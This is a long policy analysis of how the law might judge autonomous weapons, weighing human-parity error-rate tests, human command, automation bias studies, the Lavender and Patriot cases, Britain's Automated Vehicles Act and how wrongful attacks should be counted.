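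These results suggest that the public cares far more about an autonomous weapon being safer than a human than about it being equally safe. When the two drones were equally likely to hit civilians, roughly seven in eight participants still wanted the pilot, although Slotkin's test would permit the autonomous drone at that point. Coons and Reed's "safer and more reliable" test is closer to the point where opinion changed. However, someone can prefer a pilot when the risks are equal and still think the law should allow the autonomous drone.

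About a third of the participants chose the pilot even after reading that this would put more civilians at risk. Some of them may believe that people should decide at any error rate, which fits the finding that a larger advantage for the autonomous drone won over few of them. Others may not have believed the figures. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who saw no figures put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Even those who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the pilot, so expected mistakes account for only part of the aversion to the autonomous drone.

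The experiment also tested two of the moral objections. The fifth group read that the drones were equally risky and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful civilian deaths, but this did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants about dignity, including whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Across all groups, those more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was not significant in the groups where that drone was the safer option. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 41% thought that being killed by the program was less ethical than being killed by a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity, so many people seem to share the philosophers' unease for reasons other than dignity.

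*Mind over Metal*, a later paper by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Americans or to the choice of Boko Haram as the enemy.

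Other research finds more resistance in principle. Horowitz and Maxey (*Morally opposed?*, 2026) found in two large American surveys that moral conviction was common, although some people's views depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, the lowest rating went to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle rated this system lower, but a belief that AI benefits society predicted its ratings more strongly. The survey did not vary the system's accuracy, so we can't tell how many objectors would have accepted a more accurate one.

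### Public opinion and the moral question

Public opinion may have some legal weight. The Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies, and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a 2013 survey. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, she recalls that a majority of Americans opposed the weapons, as did a majority of military personnel. Horowitz then ran an experiment in which support rose when he presented the weapons favourably. In a reply on the blog that same year, he argued that opinion was still too malleable to show a violation of the clause.

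Opinions that change easily are weak evidence for either side. If a favourable description can produce support, an unfavourable one can probably produce opposition. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, criticise the design of many of these surveys. Experiments also present the error rates to participants as facts, whereas a real public would hear them from a defence department that wanted the weapon and might keep the figures classified.

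Even a perfect survey would measure only what people accept, and people can accept things that are wrong. Prisoners would have just as strong a claim against torture if most people came to accept it. For the same reason, the change between 13% and 61% does not refute Heyns. The participants who switched may have judged correctly that civilian lives matter more than who makes the decision, or they may have given up something important for a modest gain in accuracy. Finding out which would require returning to the arguments about dignity, deliberation and reasons. The surveys are more useful for predicting politics. A ban that depends on public distrust of the machines' accuracy could lose much of its support once people believe that the machines make fewer mistakes than pilots.

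## The case for requiring both a performance test and human command

Someone can doubt that humans must always make the decision to attack, whatever a weapon's error rate, and still think that a low error rate is not enough to permit its use. On this view, a weapon must perform at least as well as trained crews, and a commander must also control it. This would rule out a drone that makes twice as many mistakes as a trained crew, even if an officer watched it closely. It would also rule out one that makes half as many if nobody has decided where it may go and nobody could call it back.

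Wesley and Poynton come close to this position, since they want accurate weapons to stay under commanders who set limits and answer for the results. Section 1647 of the Senate defence bill also combines the two conditions by requiring more testing for more dangerous weapons and keeping a duty to allow for human judgment.

The performance test and human command are both necessary, even though an accurate weapon leaves a commander fewer mistakes to catch. An error rate is an average over the conditions of a trial, so it can't replace a commander's judgment about a particular place and time. Command can't make up for bad software either, because if a weapon proposes 300 targets an hour, its operator has only 12 seconds to correct each one.

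### What command adds

Commanders exercise much of their control before launch. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target in 2% of its attacks on open roads in daylight. That rate may not hold in a market town at dusk. A commander who limits the drone to attacking army trucks on one stretch of road for two hours keeps it in the conditions where the 2% applies. The limits also cap the damage if the figure is wrong. A drone that carries four missiles and flies for two hours can make at most four wrongful attacks, while one that rearms and patrols for a month could make hundreds.

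A commander also has to foresee what an attack will do. The error rate measures how often the drone mistakes something else for an army truck, but not whether a real truck is parked beside a clinic. An attack on that truck might hit what the commander intended and still do excessive harm to civilians. To judge the likely harm in advance, the commander needs to know who uses the road at the time of the attack, how large the explosion will be, and how the drone behaves when a target drives into a village.

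After launch, refugees may start using the road or the enemy unit may surrender, and then someone needs the power to stop the attack. According to Just Security, the Senate defence bill defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Because of the "or", a commander who could watch the drone but not stop it might satisfy that part of the definition.

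Finally, control requires a named person in charge. Investigators may not be able to blame that person for every mistake, but an officer who expects investigators to ask why the drone was over a particular road has a reason to find out beforehand where engineers tested it.

Radio jamming is the hardest case for requiring both a performance test and human command. ARI, the advocacy group that published *Hands on the Trigger*, regards jamming as the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that must wait for permission becomes useless when the link fails. It adds that the risk of an unintended attack is also highest then, since nobody can intervene. Supporters of both requirements could still allow some of these drones under tighter limits when a commander can't recall them, with a smaller area, a shorter flight and only targets that look nothing like civilian objects. An armed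 force could then still attack warships or radar stations, but perhaps not trucks on a road that farmers use, so it would lose some military advantage.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law already compares self-driving cars with human drivers. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a self-driving vehicle that can travel safely and legally. The secretary judges safety with the help of a statement of principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

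An automated vehicle has a harder test to pass if it is compared with a careful and competent driver rather than the average driver. *Automated Vehicles*, a consultation paper (Department for Transport, 2026), notes that average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Slotkin's waiver compares the weapon with trained operators, but their documented error rate could include mistakes they made after 18 hours awake. Comparing the weapon with a rested and attentive crew would be stricter.

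In June 2026 the department proposed requiring cars only to match careful and competent drivers. It argued that a draft international regulation used the same standard, that nobody had defined a higher one, and that asking for more would delay cars that could save lives. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought that standard too low for machines with such good sensors.

The British standard may not end up as an error rate. When researchers held workshops on it for the department, members of the public mostly described careful driving by what drivers do, such as anticipating hazards, and rarely by how often they crash. Government agencies have also drawn up a set of driving behaviours for automated vehicles, based on how they assess human drivers.

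A car that passes the test still needs someone responsible for it. The Act requires each authorisation to have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping the car up to standard. In practice this will probably be the manufacturer or software developer. The rules must aim to ensure that the company is reputable, financially sound and competent. If the car can travel with nobody ready to take over, the government can also license an operator to detect and deal with problems on the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives maintenance and breakdowns as examples of the operator's work.

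| | Automated Vehicles Act | Slotkin's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | Careful and competent drivers | Trained operators doing equivalent work |
| Limits on use | The authorisation must specify locations and circumstances | The notice to Congress must state the area and period |
| Who judges the evidence | The transport secretary, who does not make or run the cars | The defence secretary, whose department wants the weapon |
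| Who answers for later performance | An authorised company | Nobody specified |
| What the public can see | A register of authorisations and the companies responsible | An unclassified notice, perhaps without the error rates |

The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and can suspend one on suspicion while investigating. A company that withholds information the secretary has formally demanded commits an offence. The government may require the company to nominate someone who consents to be responsible for the information it provides.

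The Act also protects the human user. According to the law firm Ashfords, it assures drivers that they will not be responsible for what the car does in self-driving mode. For cars that will need to hand control back to a person, the rules must aim to ensure that the person can notice the request and has enough time to prepare and take over, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. The car must also stay safe if the person never responds.

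This makes the Act only a partial precedent for requiring both a performance test and human command. It combines a performance test with clear responsibility but doesn't require human supervision. It defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately.

It is also untested. The secretary can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement of principles, which was still a draft in June 2026. The government expects to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

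### What does not carry over to war

Of the legal rules for self-driving cars, the one that frees users from responsibility is the least suited to war. A passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses a destination, while a commander who releases an armed drone decides that people in a certain area may die. If the law freed the commander from responsibility too, the person with the most control over where and when the drone attacks would have less reason to use that control well.

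Making a company responsible would also achieve less for weapons than for self-driving cars. A British pedestrian hit by a self-driving car lives under the government that authorised the car, and can complain to a regulator, a court or a member of Parliament. The family in the farm truck lives abroad, and the immunity rules that protect American weapons manufacturers would probably defeat a lawsuit even if the company could afford to pay damages.

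Cars can usually fail safely by slowing down and stopping, and a drone hunting trucks can similarly hold its fire. But if a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may die while a defensive weapon waits for instructions. A rule that a weapon must do nothing when its operator fails to respond would therefore suit the drone but not the ship's defensive weapon.

The evidence is also better for self-driving cars than for autonomous weapons. The Department for Transport cites research by the self-driving taxi company Waymo, which reports that its cars reduced serious-injury crashes by 85% over 56.7 million miles in the United States. The department cautions that one company's results may not apply to others. No armed force will have a comparable record for an autonomous drone before it first uses one. An enemy also has reason to deceive a drone, whereas other drivers seldom try to make a taxi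 misread the road.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Human command protects civilians only if the people involved sometimes change what the weapon does. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the Senate provision needed more detail to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial". He is partly worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

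Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this tendency on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as its tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft from a partly hidden image. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

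People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and less often when they themselves had done well during practice.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, though. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so most of them had good reason to want help. The switching rate also counts everyone who followed the advice, whether the advice was good or bad.

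A later study separated the two and tested future officers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the advice against the picture.

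| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were much less likely to let the machine mislead them, even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained supervisors, but the cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in 12 in rounds where they could have seen that it was wrong.

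The 45% figure probably exaggerates how much more often people distrust good advice than accept bad advice. The study counted participants as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, we would expect about 519 trials with AI advice if no trials were excluded, and the study analysed 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

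Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, although they acknowledge that the study can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. The cadets also took it as a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, not in combat.

The experiment was probably also easier than supervising a weapon because participants identified the aircraft themselves before they got the machine's answer, so they had an opinion to defend. A drone's supervisor may first see a truck after the machine has labeled it "military". The experiment also couldn't measure whether people would notice a problem the machine hadn't flagged, which is a large part of a supervisor's job.

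The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as good judgment, and in real life it often would be. But in the experiment, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A certificate that a drone errs no more often than trained crews would be a much stronger label, and an operator might reasonably see little point in checking.

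Better software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these mistakes when an aid is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The two conditions can therefore work against each other, since the weapons that do best in the performance test may be the ones people supervise least carefully.

### Lavender

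Reports about Israel's war in Gaza suggest that a human check can be very weak. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify people to assassinate, according to Fortune (2024). Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes.

According to the account, excerpted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One source said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The same report also claims, according to The Conversation, that another system alerted the military when people on the lists returned home, often to their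 families.

Kahn and colleagues dispute part of this. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they think operators probably had more than a few seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

If they are right, the cause was policy more than automation bias. That is hardly reassuring, because a commander who accepts a level of confidence also accepts a number of mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that commanders accept 90% confidence and the software's confidence is accurate. Of 1,000 people on the list, about 100 will not be fighters. At 20 seconds each, one officer can approve the whole list in under six hours. If the officer checks only that each person is male, and ten of the 100 are women, the check removes those ten and leaves the other 90 on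 the list.

Suppose analysts without the software also wrongly listed one person in ten. The software would match the human baseline and a human would have approved every name, so on paper the army would have met both the performance test and the requirement for human involvement. Requiring both isn't enough unless the law also specifies what the person has to check.

The pace of recent American operations raises a similar question. Just Security reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, about ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. That is one target every 86 seconds, though reviewers could have spent far longer on each, since many people can work at once. Half an hour on each target would have taken 500 hours of work, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. There is no public record of how much time the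 reviewers had.

### The crew, the software or both

If a human check can be anything from careful to worthless, it matters which humans the law compares the weapon with. Slotkin's test uses trained operators, but it's unclear whether they may use software. An air force that already has the software could use it as Murray's gunner would, to recommend targets that a crew member approves or rejects.

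In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attacks, a crew without software hits the wrong target 30 times, and the software alone would do so 20 times. A human reviewer can stop some of those 20 attacks but will also stop some of the 980 lawful ones by mistake.

| Who decides | Wrongful attacks | Lawful attacks stopped by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Crew without software | 30 | – |
| Software alone | 20 | 0 |
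| Software and a rushed reviewer, who stops 10% of wrongful attacks and 1% of lawful ones | 18 | About 10 |
| Software and a careful reviewer, who stops 50% of wrongful attacks and 5% of lawful ones | 10 | 49 |

The software performs much better than the crew, so it would pass a comparison with people working alone. But removing the careful reviewer would double the number of wrongful attacks. For the drone over the road, where there is usually time to look again, it seems fairer to compare the software alone with the software and reviewer together, because that team is what the air force would give up.

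Comparing the software with the team would reward a department for neglecting supervision. If the department gives its reviewers too little time and training, the team does barely better than the software alone, which then needs only a small improvement to pass. To prevent this, the law could require a comparison with reviewers who have adequate time, training and information, much as Britain compares self-driving cars with careful human drivers.

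A careful reviewer can also do harm. Some of the 49 trucks that got away may have been carrying shells to guns that later killed friendly soldiers. A reviewer who stopped 30% of lawful attacks might weaken an army more than it could accept, even if civilians were safer. And if the target will be gone in two seconds, or the radio link is down, there is no human team to compare the weapon with.

These figures also suggest that officials should test the weapon and its operators together whenever the plan includes operators. Schiff's bill comes closest, since it would require assessments of how people and the machine interact, in tests with a realistic civilian presence. Just Security doubts that the bills as a group would ensure that testing captures failures of this kind. A result for the team would also hold only at the pace tested, since reviewers who stop half the mistakes at 20 targets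 a day may stop hardly any at 200.

### Minimum decision times and other ways to make review real

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive weapons that must fire without delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people can't form a minimal understanding of a situation in less than about three seconds, and that they gain little from more than about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car.

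Five seconds is very little time for these decisions. A driver looking up at a motorway has to notice where the other cars are, while a drone operator may have to work out whether the load under a tarpaulin is hay or rockets. ARI's own account of the 2003 Patriot missile accidents is also evidence against a five-second minimum. In one accident, a battery shot down a British Tornado less than ten seconds after detecting it. ARI concludes that an operator can't process and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less.

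ARI describes five seconds as a deliberately conservative floor, and acknowledges that time is necessary but not sufficient. The second Patriot accident shows why time is not sufficient. After the Tornado was lost, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. A tactical director then ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, and the system automatically attacked another friendly aircraft. He either didn't know it would do this or forgot under pressure. More time would have helped him only if he had understood what his order would do.

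What a weapon does when the delay ends matters at least as much as how long the delay lasts. ARI wants its rule to make semi-autonomous operation, in which a weapon waits for a person to approve the target, the norm. But a delay alone doesn't achieve this. If a drone fires after five seconds without a response, an operator who is distracted or watching three other screens has in effect approved the attack. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would still count as autonomous.

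The British Act handles this better for cars. It requires rules that aim to give the person enough time to take over and to keep everyone safe if they don't, but it doesn't set a number of seconds. A similar rule for weapons could require enough time for trained operators to catch most mistakes in tests, and require the drone to hold its fire if nobody responds. The required time would be longer for a covered truck in a village than for a tank in a desert. Defences against incoming missiles would need an exception.

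Other proposals concern what the reviewer knows. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, ARI would have suppliers document how their software tends to fail and where nobody should use it. The Senate defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage an AI system. Beyer's House bill would require someone to check each target against a source that AI did not generate alone, which would have been a much better check on Lavender's lists than confirming the sex of the person named. Operators could also record their own assessment of a target before they see the software's output, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would take longer but would also help keep them in practice.

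None of these measures guarantees that the review works, so someone has to test it. Testers could plant known mistakes among the recommendations in exercises, such as a school bus labelled as a troop carrier, and count how many the operators stop. If they stop 36 out of 40, their approval is a meaningful check. If they stop four, the Pentagon could slow the pace, retrain the operators or redesign the screen, but it shouldn't count their approval as human control until they catch more of the mistakes.

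## What counts as an error, and whether equal rates mean equal harm

Testers who plant a school bus among the targets in an exercise know in advance that attacking it is a mistake. In a war, people have to decide afterwards which attacks were mistakes, and the count depends on how they define a mistake. They could count attacks with a result the commander didn't intend, attacks on something the law protects, or attacks that harm civilians. Slotkin's certification counts only the first kind.

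### Intent, lawful targets and civilian harm

All three definitions of error cover a drone mistaking a farm truck for an army truck and killing the family inside. Other cases meet only one or two of the definitions.

| What happens | Against commander intent? | Unlawful target? | Civilians harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone destroys an army truck on an empty road outside its assigned area | Yes | No | No |
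| It mistakes an empty school bus for a troop carrier and destroys it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It destroys an army truck as ordered, and the blast kills a passing driver, a risk the commander had foreseen and lawfully accepted | No | No | Yes |
| A commander orders it to destroy ambulances carrying wounded civilians, and it does | No | Yes | Yes |

If each of these happened five times in 1,000 attacks, every definition would give an error rate of 1%, but each would count a different set of attacks.

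The most troubling case is an order to attack ambulances. A drone that carries out the order has no error recorded against it, but a human crew might refuse. If the Pentagon recorded the refusal as a result inconsistent with commander intent, the human error rate would rise and the standard would be easier for the drone to meet. Slotkin could avoid this by defining commander intent as lawful intent, but her bill doesn't define the term.

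US attacks on suspected drug traffickers may be a real example of unlawful attacks that went as intended. Just Security reports that US Southern Command has killed more than 200 people in these attacks in the Pacific and the Caribbean. The publication regards the dead as civilians killed outside any armed conflict. If that is right, the attacks were probably unlawful. But if every missile hit the boat its commander had chosen, an error count that compared results with the commander's intent would show no errors.

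Intent can also be described more or less broadly. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts that the crew believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office, because they were using an outdated map. They hit the building they meant to hit, but it wasn't what they thought it was. A tester would call the attack a success if they scored it against the assigned coordinates, but a failure if they scored it against the purpose of the mission. The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, raises the same difficulty, since planners still had the site on file as a military facility.

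Misidentification is also only one way an attack can go wrong. Hathaway and Khan analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Besides mistaken targets, they describe cases in which nobody noticed civilians were present, the bomb set off a second explosion, civilians entered the area after the weapon's release, or planners misjudged the likely harm. We would learn little about these from testing how well a drone sorts vehicles.

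### Mistakes that the law excuses

Humanitarian law has no permitted error rate and, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes, no table for calculating whether the civilian harm from an attack is proportionate. The legal test is whether the people responsible for a particular attack behaved properly, given what they knew.

An American military tribunal applied this approach in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway. He argued that he had needed to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. The judges acquitted him on this charge because they judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) summarises research that casts doubt on Rendulic's account of his motives but finds that the rule against judging with hindsight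 is now well established. The mistake must be both honest and reasonable. Commanders who don't check the information available to them fail the second requirement.

Marko Milanovic, a lawyer cited by Hathaway and Khan, illustrates the difference with two NATO attacks from 1999. In one, a pilot bombed a railway bridge, a lawful target, without knowing that a train was about to cross it. In the other, a crew bombed the Chinese embassy, a mistake Milanovic considers honest but probably unreasonable because there were feasible ways to avoid it. In the bridge attack, the pilot fired a second bomb that also hit the train, and a committee advising the war crimes prosecutor could not agree on whether that was reckless.

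Lawyers also disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night and running towards a military base with machetes they carry for protection. An automated defence system flags them as a threat, they ignore the warnings, and human sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile. The commander authorises the system to fire. Some scholars think this would violate the rule whatever the commander believed. Others think directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake could negate. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in court decisions and state practice.

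*Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, explains that international law doesn't recognise mistake of fact as a separate excuse for a state that has broken a rule. This is compatible with Pacholska's finding, because a reasonable mistake may mean that the state never broke the rule.

In another version of Pacholska's example, the system fires on the villagers without human approval. No human has formed a mistaken belief about them, so an investigator would presumably have to ask whether it was reasonable to switch on the system at that base that night, given its known weaknesses. If a human crew had fired, the investigator would ask whether the crew's belief about what they saw was reasonable. A drone and a crew could therefore make the same mistake about the same truck, and one attack might be lawful and the other not.

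Violations can also occur without errors. *The conduct of hostilities, attack effects and criminal accountability* (2024) points out that the law almost always defines war crimes in attack decisions by conduct, not result. A crew that fires without making a feasible check and happens to hit a real army truck has broken the duty to verify its target, even though nothing in its record looks wrong.

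Suppose crews hit the wrong target in 20 of 1,000 attacks. In 15 of these they made a reasonable mistake, and in five they skipped a check they could have made. They skipped the check in another 40 attacks but still hit the right target. They therefore made 20 errors and broke the law 45 times, with only five attacks counting as both. If a drone replaced them and made 20 errors in 1,000 attacks, its error rate would match theirs, but we would not know whether the people using it had obeyed the law more or less often than the crews.

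Calling an attack a mistake doesn't make it lawful. An internal Pentagon investigation blamed the Minab strike on faulty intelligence, dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. Both findings could be right. Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness is enough for some war crimes under customary law, although the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires more. The mission's report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the work of the UN Human Rights Council.

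### Few targets among many vehicles

Even with an agreed definition of error, a very accurate weapon may attack mostly civilians if there are few real targets around. Suppose software correctly identifies 98.8% of military vehicles and 98.8% of civilian ones. Small Wars Journal repeats this figure from General Murray, who gave it for experimental algorithms. The example assumes that it applies equally to both kinds of vehicle.

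On a road where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the software would flag about 9.9 of the 10 military vehicles and 11.9 (1.2%) of the 990 civilian ones. About 12 of the 22 flagged vehicles would be civilian. If a drone attacked every flagged vehicle, more than half of its attacks would be on civilian vehicles, even though the software had classified 988 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
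|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 494 | 6 | 1% |
| 100 | 98.8 | 10.8 | 10% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 55% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 92% |

In general, if *m* is the military share of the traffic, *s* is the share of military vehicles that the software recognises, and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, the civilian share of flagged vehicles is:

*f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *sm*]

To get this down to one in 20 on the road with 10 military vehicles, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 1,900, instead of one in 83.

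A human crew that was right 98.8% of the time about each kind of vehicle would also flag 12 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones, so this result is no argument for keeping the crew. But the mix of traffic does affect the comparison. If the crew's record comes from a front where half the vehicles are military and the drone's comes from a road used mainly by farmers, the drone will look much worse than it is, and if the places are reversed, it will look much better. The "equivalent conditions" in Slotkin's bill would have to include a similar mix of traffic.

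People may adjust to the mix of military and civilian vehicles in a way software does not. A crew that knows the army rarely uses a road will probably want more evidence before it calls a vehicle military. Engineers can build this caution into software, but they need to know the mix in advance, and it may change when a convoy arrives or refugees start to flee.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Another sensor, also right 98.8% of the time, would then wrongly confirm an average of only about 0.14 of the 12 civilian vehicles among the 22 flagged. The second check would hardly help if both sensors misclassified the same vehicles, such as those carrying hay under a tarpaulin.

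### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries faced a similar shortage of real targets during the invasion of Iraq. Their job was to shoot down ballistic missiles, though they could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. According to a summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

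The Patriot system mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and batteries shot both down, killing three people. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. He argued that if Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an airplane, it needed much more restrictive firing rules.

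Nobody has to dispute the facts to get very different error rates from them:

- **Per engagement.** Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American batteries. Two were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%.
- **Per sortie.** Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%.
- **Per observation.** With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board puts the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. On that basis, the rate is around one in a million or lower.

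A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the rate per observation, while a pilot would care most about the rate per sortie. The rate per engagement is how often a decision to fire was wrong, and Hawley reports that the Army found that rate unacceptable. Slotkin's test doesn't specify which denominator to use. If the Pentagon measured the weapon's errors per observation and the human crew's errors per engagement, almost any weapon would pass.

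The shootdowns also show why the definition of an error matters. Both went against the commanders' intent, but a count of civilian harm would omit them because the aircraft were military. A count of broken rules might omit the Tornado too. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

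A more cautious setting might have saved the three airmen, but it could have let a missile through. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But the board thought the system's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended more operator control.

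### Severity and volume

An error rate counts every mistake once, so mistakenly hitting an empty truck raises it as much as hitting a crowded school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If the strike on the Minab school had been their only mistake that day, the error rate would have been below 0.1%, but that strike killed more than 150 people.

Slotkin's bill mentions the severity of failures but doesn't include it in the test. The notice to Congress must describe measures to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures, but the comparison with human operators covers only their probability. A drone could therefore pass by making fewer mistakes than a human crew, even if each of its mistakes killed more people.

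The number of attacks matters as well. A crew that makes 100 attacks with a 5% error rate will attack the wrong target about five times. A drone that makes 1,000 attacks with a 2% error rate will do so about 20 times. The drone's mistakes may also be deadlier, for example, if it tends to confuse buses with troop carriers.

| | Crew | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 2% |
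| Wrongful attacks | 5 | 20 |
| Civilians killed per wrongful attack | 2 | 4 |
| Civilians killed per 100 attacks | 10 | 8 |
| Total killed by mistake | 10 | 80 |

The drone is still slightly safer per attack, but it kills eight times as many civilians in total.

A defender of the human-parity standard could reply that the extra attacks have military value and may shorten the war. If the air force would have carried out all 1,000 attacks anyway, crews would have attacked the wrong target 50 times, so the drone would have prevented 30 wrongful attacks. This reply is good where the drone replaces crews one for one, but it fails to the extent that a cheap drone leads the air force to attack targets it would otherwise have left alone. Just Security warns that AI may lower the practical and political barriers to using force.

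Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes when there are many targets, as in Iran. Just Security cites a count by the monitoring group Airwars of 17,000 targets of American and Israeli attacks in 40 days, or 425 a day. A hypothetical error rate of 2% would mean 340 mistakes, and a rate of 0.5% would mean 85. Just Security also cautions that nobody can definitively attribute the pace to AI, although American commanders have said that AI helps them act faster.

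Pace can also affect the error rate itself. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that before the war with Iran, Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Officials said the speed of the campaign left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection teams, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

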